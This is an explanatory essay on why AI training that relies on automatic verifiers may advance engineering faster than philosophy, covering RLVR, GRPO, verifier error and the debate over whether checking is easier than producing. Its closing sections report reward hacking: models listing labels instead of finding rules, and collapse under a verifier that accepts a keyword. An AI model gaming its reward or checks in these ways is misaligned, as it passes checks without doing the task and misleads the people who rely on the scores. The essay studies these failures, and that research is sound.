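# Why AI might automate engineering faster than philosophy: the argument from verifiable feedback

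## The argument and the background it needs

AI developers get their best results on tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as writing software and solving mathematical problems with definite answers. Philosophy, ethics and much of strategy can't be scored this way. Several writers on AI have concluded that AI will take over technical work well before it can do good philosophy. Some of them think this order is dangerous, since people may face hard philosophical and strategic decisions in the meantime.

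To test a program that sorts a list of names, a programmer can write a few hundred test lists with the right output for each, run the program on them, and know within seconds whether it passes. An example from philosophy is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in the theory of rational choice. A predictor with an excellent record has put $1,000 in a clear box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take the closed box alone. You may take the closed box or both boxes. People who take only the closed box almost always get $1 million. But the predictor has already acted, and whatever it did, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

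Philosophers have disagreed about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Playing the game for real money would not settle the dispute, because both camps already agree on how much each kind of player would win. They disagree about whether such winnings show which choice is rational. An AI system could write ten thousand answers to the problem, but nobody has a test for whether any of them is correct.

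People can still read the answers and judge them, but this is slow. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, run by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, accepted essays written mainly by AI until 31 October 2026. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, judges the entries. The organisers promise results at the end of January, so one round of scores, based on expert opinion, will take about three months.

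### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model in stages by adjusting those numbers.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text from the web, books and other sources. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the real continuation more probable. Nobody has to judge whether the text is true or well argued. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, including whatever philosophy the text contains.

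A pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore use supervised finetuning, in which they collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. This works about as well as the examples allow.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from examples. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers adopted around 2022, people choose which answers they prefer, and a second network trained to predict those preferences provides the score. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. *2025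 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) described RLVR as the major new training stage that AI laboratories added that year.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a pretrained model and, with no worked examples at all, trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward was a plain sum:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

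For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. For a programming contest problem, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The model earned the format reward by separating its reasoning from its answer as instructed. DeepSeek did not use learned scoring networks at this stage because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek added another round of reinforcement learning for human preferences when it built the finished model.

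An essay on Newcomb's problem has no final answer that a program can check. It belongs with the tasks that developers score using preferences, a kind of score DeepSeek did not trust for long training runs on reasoning. Automatic checks produced problem-solving strategies as well as right answers. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy reports that models trained against such checks learn by themselves to split problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until something works.

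RLVR is only part of training. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, judged that reasoning models and RLVR had dominated the year's development, but called pretraining the required foundation for everything else. Models have therefore already been trained on a lot of philosophy, but they lack a way to practise it against a reliable score.

### The premises

The argument has five premises and two conclusions. A "verifier" here is any procedure that scores an attempt at a task, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or a judge.

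P1. Current training improves a skill fastest where a verifier can score attempts cheaply, quickly and reliably.

P2. Code, mathematics and much engineering have verifiers of this kind. Philosophy, ethics and much strategy do not.

P3. Skill does not carry over enough from the checkable fields to the others.

P4. No substitute for the missing verifier will be good enough in time.

C1. Therefore AI will automate engineering well before it can produce philosophy of comparable quality.

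P5. People will need good philosophical and strategic judgement by the time AI has automated engineering.

C2. Therefore the gap is dangerous.

P1 and P2 have the most direct support from the way developers now work, but C1 does not follow from them alone. A model might become a good philosopher without a philosophical verifier if training on proofs and programs improved its reasoning in general. Machine-learning researchers call this transfer, and P3 is the premise that there will not be enough of it. Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to doubt P3 in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research group Forethought. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for answering Newcomb's problem correctly, yet it produced creatures who can think about it. Developers might also find a substitute for the verifier, perhaps panels of philosophers or other AI systems that people have reason to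 trust as judges. P4 is the premise that any such substitute will come too late or work too badly. Anyone who rejects either P3 or P4 can therefore reject the argument for C1.

"Comparable quality" in C1 should mean that AI can do an expert engineer's job or an expert philosopher's, with as few errors and as good judgement as the expert. Passable work is too low a standard, because language models already write passable philosophy, and they wrote passable code years before anyone would have let them run a software project.

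P5 is about which decisions will come up and when, not about machine learning. A reader could accept the argument through C1 and still expect no harm, because they think the philosophical questions can wait.

### Two sources

The argument grew up in two places, and the people who made the early versions wanted different things from it.

The older source is Wei Dai, a computer engineer well known for his early work on cryptocurrency systems, who has written about AI safety and decision theory for many years. His interest is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, has an index page called *Meta-Philosophy* that lists a post of his on the subject from July 2010. He published two more essays there on 10 February 2019. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term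 future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that every way he knew of to do so in a world with powerful AI looked difficult. This argument is a precursor of P5. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he described philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method, and called it the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can end a dispute.

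The feedback argument came up in the comments under the first essay, though neither essay made it central. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that technology may well advance faster than philosophy, but pointed out that it has done so without AI. The relevant claim, he said, is that AI will make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would, and he was not convinced of it. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there, and the internet holds plenty of philosophical writing for a model to learn from. Dai answered that technology has ground truths, meaning correct answers that hold whatever any judge thinks, and that researchers can reach them through experiments and real-world results. Philosophy has no counterpart, he said, so developers can push machine learning much harder in technology without it going wrong. The exchange took place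 almost six years before DeepSeek published its training method, and it contains P1 and P2 in outline.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the philosophical competence of AI, that is, its ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), he compared the problem to image generators' trouble drawing hands. A commenter asked why AI would not acquire philosophical skill by default, from existing literature and human grading. Dai replied that he was quite uncertain, and that he thought the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk. In April 2024, Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, with Dai as one of the judges. Cotton-Barratt defined philosophy, roughly, as looking for answers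 by thinking "without the ability to observe answers", and worried that the automation of smart actions would outpace the automation of wise ones.

The second source is practical machine learning. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He claimed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make a task suitable, including speed and low noise, and predicted a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on checkable tasks, a prospect he found exciting.

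Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view that November by drawing on economic history. In *Verifiability*, he argues that the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. For AI, the best guide is whether someone can verify the work, because a model can then practise it. Other skills have to come from imitation or from generalisation, which he thinks can only be hoped for. He lists creative and strategic tasks among those that lag.

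Wei and Karpathy supply P1, most of P2 and something close to C1. Neither essay mentions philosophy or presents the lag as a danger. The claim that the lag is dangerous comes from Dai. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he combined the two ideas, saying that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, partly because training needs huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and these fields have neither. He added that AI might even set such fields back by producing persuasive bad ideas. In a June 2026 podcast, Forethought was still asking him whether the lag is inevitable.

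### Slower, later and never

People who discuss this argument easily confuse three claims about AI and philosophy. The first is that AI improves more slowly at philosophy than at engineering. The second is that AI will reach expert level in philosophy later than in engineering. The third is that AI will never do good philosophy.

The argument only has to show that AI would automate philosophy later than engineering, but slower progress in philosophy does not guarantee that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs 60 more points to automate engineering and gains 20 a year, while it needs 20 more points to automate philosophy and gains 10 a year. It would automate philosophy in two years and engineering in three, despite improving at philosophy half as fast.

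The comparison also depends on what counts as engineering. Tom Davidson, in reply to Dai, expected AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding but more than science and technology. Davidson reasoned that experiments take time, while philosophy needs only thought. Dai has noted the same possibility. A new jet engine has to run on a test stand however clever its designer is, so C1 is most plausible for software and mathematics, and weaker for engineering that requires physical tests. Davidson granted, however, that AI will not accelerate philosophy at all if it cannot do philosophy properly.

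The claim that AI will never automate philosophy is much harder to defend, and the argument is better off without it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, but still puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and places current models somewhere between most undergraduates and PhD students. In 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor working with a PhD student. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported that the journal then decided to prohibit AI-authored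 work. The episode counts against the claim that AI will never automate philosophy. Because philosophy lacks a verifier and Goldstein, a human expert, did the checking instead, it is only weak evidence against the claim that AI will automate philosophy later than engineering.

The delay between automating engineering and automating philosophy also has to be long enough to matter. A delay of a few weeks would probably do no harm, but people could make a great many decisions in ten years. Dai, Wei and Karpathy don't say in these essays how long they expect the delay to be.

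## What makes an answer checkable

P1 and P2 both depend on whether a verifier can score an attempt, and many procedures can do that. A spell-checker and a philosophy examiner can both score an essay, but neither score establishes whether the essay's conclusion is true.

A task is checkable for a given purpose if someone has a verifier that scores attempts accurately, quickly and cheaply enough for that purpose. A company choosing an architect can spend a week judging one set of drawings, but that would be too slow for a training run that has to score millions of attempts.

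Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a measure for the simplest case, where every answer is right or wrong and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

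pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The verifier gain is the rise from p to this figure. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the model's attempts are right, 90% of the accepted answers are right. If only one attempt in a hundred is right, only about 8% of the accepted answers are right, because wrong attempts are so common that the 10% accepted outnumber the right answers. A verifier that is good enough for routine problems can therefore be nearly useless for very hard ones.

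### Five properties and three

Wei's list of what makes a task suitable for training has five entries:

1. Agreed truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
2. Speed: a check takes seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the score follows the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

Karpathy instead describes the environment in which a model practises. It must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt.

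Efficiency covers Wei's speed and scale, and also the resources needed to make each attempt. Rewardability overlaps with the rest of Wei's list but is a weaker condition, since it requires a score but not a correct one. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a computer can measure perfectly but which is a poor guide to whether the videos are any good.

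Wei's list doesn't include resetting, probably because his examples are mostly puzzles and programs, which anyone can restart. But resetting matters a lot elsewhere. For example, a government can't try a tax reform for ten years, put the country back as it was and try another.

Wei calls agreed truth "objective truth", a term that combines being true with being agreed on. People sometimes agree on something false, and they sometimes dispute a question that has a true answer. The distinction rarely matters in mathematics, because a proof usually brings agreement.

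### How much of verifier's law is a law

In stating verifier's law, Wei calls the ease of training AI on a task "proportional" to how verifiable the task is. He gives no unit for either quantity, so "proportional" can only be a figure of speech. He also doesn't weigh the five properties against each other, so the law can't be used to decide whether a fast, noisy check is better than a slow, exact one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) does put verifiability on a scale from 0 to 1, in a mathematical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. In that model, people still have work to do even when the check is perfect, because knowing that an output is wrong doesn't tell you what the right output would be.

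The law's other half, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, risks being true by definition. If AI fails for years at a task that is easy to check, a defender of the law can always say the task was unsolvable. The programmer Keles makes this point with prime factorisation. You can check a proposed list of prime factors by multiplying them together, and the result is fast, exact and indisputable. Yet Keles doubts that a model could learn from such checks to factor any number it is given, because they don't show how wrong a wrong answer is. In chess or programming, a learner can compare two attempts and learn from the difference. Keles therefore proposes that the limit on AI is verifiable progress, meaning a check that can tell better failures from worse ones.

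Wei could reply that factoring was never an easy case because it lacks graded reward. But he also says developers can make up for a right-or-wrong score by averaging it over many examples. That helps only if the model gets some of them right, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, the average would stay at zero.

His evidence is also weaker than it looks. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks contain hardly any uncheckable tasks for comparison, and AI's progress on them is equally consistent with AI having improved at everything.

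A falsifiable version of the law is that if two tasks are equally hard for people and equally well covered in a model's training text, the model should need less training to reach a given level of performance on the one with the better check. P1 requires only this comparison.

### Six ways to lack a check

People call a task unverifiable for at least six different reasons.

An answer may be impossible to check because the question has no correct answer. If the beauty of a poem depends entirely on who is reading it, no verdict on its beauty is correct or incorrect. A question may also have a correct answer that we can't currently find. With perfect play, chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but nobody has worked out which.

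Other answers take a long time to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Others take too much work to check. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, imagines a model that has to pull one number out of a table in each of a million PDF files. To check any of its answers, you have to open the file, find the table and read the number yourself.

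A verdict can also be noisy. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review changes to their projects' code without telling them where the changes came from. Human programmers had written 47 of these changes, and the projects had adopted them years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 (METR, 2026).

Finally, people may dispute what counts as a good answer, as they do with Newcomb's problem.

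Money solves the problem of cost. Repeating reviews reduces noise if the errors are random, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Neither money nor repetition resolves a dispute, because developers must take a side before they can score any answers. If some philosophical questions have no true answer, AI has nothing to find, and the argument would not apply to them.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal version of part of this. He defines a task's reliability ceiling, R*, as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. What remains splits in two:

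1 − R* = δr + δu

δr is uncertainty that more information would remove, and δu is uncertainty that nothing could remove because there is no fixed right output. Both are zero for arithmetic and formal proofs. A medical diagnosis has some δr, which further tests can reduce. Creative writing and open-ended advice have some δu, and Majumdar calls such tasks unverifiable.

This scheme distinguishes questions we lack the information to answer from questions that have no true answer, but it ignores the effort of checking. The result of perfect play in chess follows from the rules, so it would count as fully verifiable even though nobody can verify it. A moral theory can't be classified this way until someone settles whether there are moral truths, which is itself disputed.

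Most real tasks are partly checkable, and they lack the rest of the check for more than one reason.

| Task | What someone can check now | What that leaves open | Why the rest is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether each step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended | Someone has to judge the meaning |
| Unit-tested function | Whether it gives the right output on the test inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs | Noise: tests miss errors or reject good code |
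| Maintainable code | Whether it runs, and what reviewers think of it | Whether programmers can still change it easily in three years | Late, noisy, partly disputed |
| Bridge design | Calculated loads, compliance with building codes | The actual ground, the workmanship, decades of wear | Costly and late |
| Diet | Weight and blood tests after some weeks | Effects on disease and length of life | Late, costly, noisy |
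| Ten-year business plan | The arithmetic, the early sales | Whether another plan would have done better | Late, noisy; the comparison is out of reach |
| Moral theory | Consistency, and its verdicts on particular cases | Whether its principles are true | Disputed; the truth may be out of reach or may not exist |

### Engineering is only partly checkable

Four of the seven rows are engineering or close to it, and none of those four has a complete check. Even for proofs, a check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning, according to the manual for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Keles makes the same point about software. He doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system, because each test reflects somebody's view of what the system is for.

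Automatic tests can pass a lot of code that the people responsible for it wouldn't accept. In METR's study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI systems had written to fix real software issues. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some of the code was badly written or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and they couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. So the result is a poor guide to what current AI can do, but better evidence about the tests.

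Tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular collection of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct programs because they required details missing from the instructions. Others passed incomplete programs because they checked too little of the requested feature.

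AI can now write some of the missing tests itself. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that produces verifiers for tasks that lack them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands, the system's verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accepted wrong work.

Checks are harder to run when a task involves physical objects. A robot has to infer from imperfect cameras and sensors whether it has done its task. Each trial takes real time, and one wrong movement can break the hardware, so a verdict often has to come before the task is over. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots. It rated them on availability (how easily, early and often they give verdicts) and on credibility (how much can be learned about the task from a high score), and found that credibility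 fell as availability rose. A person watching the robot is credible but slow. The robot's own confidence signal takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the robot's model rather than the job it did.

Bridge designs are hard to check by trial and error, because engineers can't build a thousand versions of a bridge to see which ones collapse. They rely instead on calculation, safety margins and experience of earlier bridges.

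This is a problem for the argument because C1 is about AI doing an expert engineer's job, including the parts that no test covers. If skills without a verifier improve slowly, those parts of engineering should lag too, and the gap between engineering and philosophy will be smaller than P2 suggests. If AI learns to write maintainable code anyway, then either skill has spread from what the tests measured to what they didn't, which would count against P3, or some rougher kind of feedback was enough, which would count against P4.

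### When checking is as hard as finding

The generation–verification gap is the difference between the effort of producing a good answer and the effort of recognising one. Sudoku has a large gap. Filling in the grid can take an hour, while checking a full grid means looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Checking doesn't require a known solution. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, the Sudoku verifier only tests whether the grid obeys the rules.

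In chess, finding a best move is not much harder than checking whether a given move is best. If you had a quick way to check, you could find a best move by checking each legal move in turn. A position rarely has more than a few dozen legal moves, so the search would rarely take more than a few dozen times as long as a single check.

Both are hard, because the natural way to compare moves is to work out who wins after each one. Complexity theorists study this problem on n × n boards, with more pieces on larger boards, because ordinary chess has a fixed number of positions and could be solved with a large enough table. *Playing Games with Algorithms* recounts that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win from an arbitrary position is EXPTIME-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with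 the board, and that no method can solve it in polynomial time, which grows only like a fixed power of n.

The result depends on the rules about draws. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) summarises the variants. Under a generalised form of chess's fifty-move rule, where the game is a draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though probably not in polynomial time. If no position may ever repeat, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete and probably harder than the original problem.

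Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years. A program can learn from who won the game, which is easy to check, even if no one can prove that a particular move was best. An easy check on the final outcome can make up for the lack of a check on the steps. A philosophical argument doesn't end in a result that can be checked this way.

Whether checking is easier than solving for language models is a separate, practical question. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models write solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judge their own steps, and human experts marked both. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that called every step correct would get the same score for judging as for writing. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that they gained little from checking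 their own answers and more from having a model of a different family check them. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

### The Wentworth exchange

Some people who hope to delegate AI safety research to AI rely on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave this as one of five reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and called it a very general principle that also holds for alignment research.

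John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people take the intuition from NP, which is roughly the class of computer science problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than finding for many of these problems, but only because of how the class was chosen. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

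A commenter replied that someone who orders work doesn't need to be able to judge every possible program. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't follow, you send it back and ask for a clearer one. Another commenter objected that in computer science, verifying means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and Wentworth's programs came without one. A related example in the thread is the product of two large primes. It is hard to confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors if you have only the product, but easy if its maker also gives you the factors.

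Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from an adversary, who needs to find only one input that deceives the checker, while the checker has to handle every input. He said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. His critic agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but said that it is usually easy to confirm a claim that a program has a particular hole. People could therefore have one AI search for faults in another's work and check only the faults it reports. A third participant pointed out that fixing reported faults one after another never shows that none are left.

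The two also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth argued that people wouldn't notice the deceptions that had fooled them, so seeing few deceptions proves little. His critic suggested looking for faults that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in software, where people can test a doubtful claim about a security hole simply by carrying out the attack.

That reply works well for software but not for philosophy. When a critic claims to have found a flaw in an argument about Newcomb's problem, the claim is itself philosophy that people have to judge, because they can't run an attack to test it.

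In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth claimed that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it bad in ways he had failed to notice. In the comments he gave the example of a chair and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle, which he realises only when his neck starts to hurt. One reply was that he had changed the subject. His examples show that checking is hard, but making could still be harder. Noticing a refrigerator's faults, for example, is much easier than building a better one.

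For training, how hard an answer is to check matters more than whether checking it is easier than producing it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A computer can do either in an instant, so the task is perfectly checkable. Judging a refrigerator may be much easier than making one, yet still too slow and uncertain to score a million attempts. P2 can therefore hold even if Wentworth is wrong that checking is no easier than making, as long as he is right that checking is often hard.

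### Making a task checkable in advance

Wei points out that preparation can make a slow check quick. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but the operators of a programming exercise website can write a thorough set of test cases once and then run every submission against it. An answer key similarly speeds up checking in competition mathematics.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim calls an answer key privileged information, because the verifier has it and the model doesn't. Checking a bare final answer to a competition problem without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem, but a program that has the key only needs to compare two expressions. The key is needed only during training, and the hope is that the model will then solve problems that have no key.

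An answer key lets developers check any number of attempts at a problem, but only if someone has already solved it. For unsolved problems, they need a check that works without knowing the answer. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by proposing and scoring them, depends on such checks. One typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. The system can score a new arrangement by measuring the outer hexagon, even if nobody knows the best arrangement.

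Suppose someone prepared an essay question in the same way, asking whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. An answer key of "one box" would give credit to any essay that reached that conclusion, however bad its reasoning, and philosophers who favour taking both would reject the key.

A list of requirements, such as quoting opponents accurately, avoiding contradictions and answering the best-known objections, would be closer to a test suite. Developers grade essays against lists like this. The list would have the same faults that OpenAI found in programming tests. An essay could meet every requirement and still be wrong, and an original essay might fail for ignoring an objection that its argument had made irrelevant. Wei notes that it may also take longer to verify every statement in an essay than to write it.

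The author could also supply a proof along with the answer, as the commenter on Wentworth's essay recommended. A philosopher might write the argument in Lean and have the computer confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But in Newcomb's problem, there are valid arguments for taking one box and for taking both, and philosophers disagree about which premises to accept. Anyone writing a test to pick out the right premises would already have to know the answer to the problem.

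## How a checkable reward becomes skill

According to P1, models learn fast when their outputs can be scored quickly, reliably and with few resources. Testing P1 requires examining how RLVR uses passes and fails to improve a model, and what happens when some outputs are passed by mistake.

### One step of training

DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many other developers have since adopted. One step goes like this:

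1. The model writes several attempts at the same question. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

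The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

The reward doesn't identify what was good about the two passes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. That includes the false starts in a pass and the correct steps in a fail. The method can still work because, over many thousands of attempts, useful steps appear more often in passes than in fails, while the effects of irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

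If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. So the model learns only from questions it gets right some of the time. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 will contain a pass. Keles's example of prime factorisation has this problem.

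Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little, because it gives rare successes a larger effect. If only one attempt in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 for each pass when half of the attempts pass.

This takes many attempts. At each step of the training run in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. A person who spent ten minutes marking each one would need more than 400 working years.

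### The first results and newer ones

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models. The institute took models it had already trained on preferences and added a training stage that used automatic checks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, but its average over all the tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. Some training runs of the smaller model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests.

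DeepSeek's gains a few months later were much larger. During training, its model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's attempts also grew longer during training, as it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

DeepSeek also trained on preferences, but for much less time. The researchers used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the finished model's second reinforcement-learning stage, to limit reward hacking. They had trained against automatic checks for 10,400 steps. The two stages had different aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is what we would expect if P1 is true.

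*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied one training recipe to three small models. Each gained about 13 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Two Qwen models improved from 71.1% to 84.4% and from 76.0% to 89.3%, and a Llama model improved from 46.2% to 59.3%.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the check was responsible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, discusses an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model's pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable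 gains. Other researchers point to a side effect of the training method or to the model's prior strength, and the question remains unsettled.

Random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse, so Zhang and colleagues' Llama result is better evidence for P1 than their Qwen results. Such evidence is scarce because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

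### When the verifier makes mistakes

The formula from Lu and colleagues also gives the share of a model's rewards that go to right answers. Suppose 10% of the model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. About 68% of the rewarded attempts are right if the verifier also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, but only about 26% are if it accepts 30% of them.

You might expect the second verifier to teach the model mostly mistakes. If its errors are random, it usually doesn't, because each right attempt still has a 95% chance of a reward and each wrong attempt has only a 30% chance. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so the right ones come out ahead on average. Gupta and Joshi give the factor by which errors weaken the training signal:

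J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

For the two verifiers above, J is 0.90 and 0.65. In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches zero, and goes backwards below zero. (The factor is exact only without the division by the standard deviation.)

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Some models evidently tolerate much less noise than the formula predicts.

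Real verifiers can be as bad as the second one in the example. In one test on MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, usually because it couldn't handle an unexpected format. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

### Reward hacking

A model can learn to produce errors that have a pattern, but not random ones. Reward hacking starts this way, and it happens whether the reward comes from an ordinary program or from the learned scores that DeepSeek avoided.

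Helff and colleagues documented a case with a logic test. The model had to find a general rule that sorted a set of examples correctly, but the checker tested only whether each example got the right label. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. After about 250 training steps, the gap between the checker's score and the model's real performance kept widening. The checker was an ordinary program that made no random errors and worked exactly as designed. A stricter checker almost eliminated the problem.

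Flaws like this matter more as training continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's attempts are right, 0.1% use a trick that the verifier always accepts, and the rest are plainly wrong. The verifier accepts 95% of the right attempts and 5% of the plainly wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After ten rounds, about 98% of attempts are right. But the trick becomes slightly more common relative to right answers every round. After about 90 rounds the two are equally common, and after 200 rounds more than 99% of attempts use the trick. A developer who tested the verifier on the model's first thousand attempts would have seen the trick about once.

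Egashira and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of collapse by training a model on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The same would happen in the invented example, because training would favor right answers, which are accepted 95% of the time, over a trick that is accepted 50% of the time.

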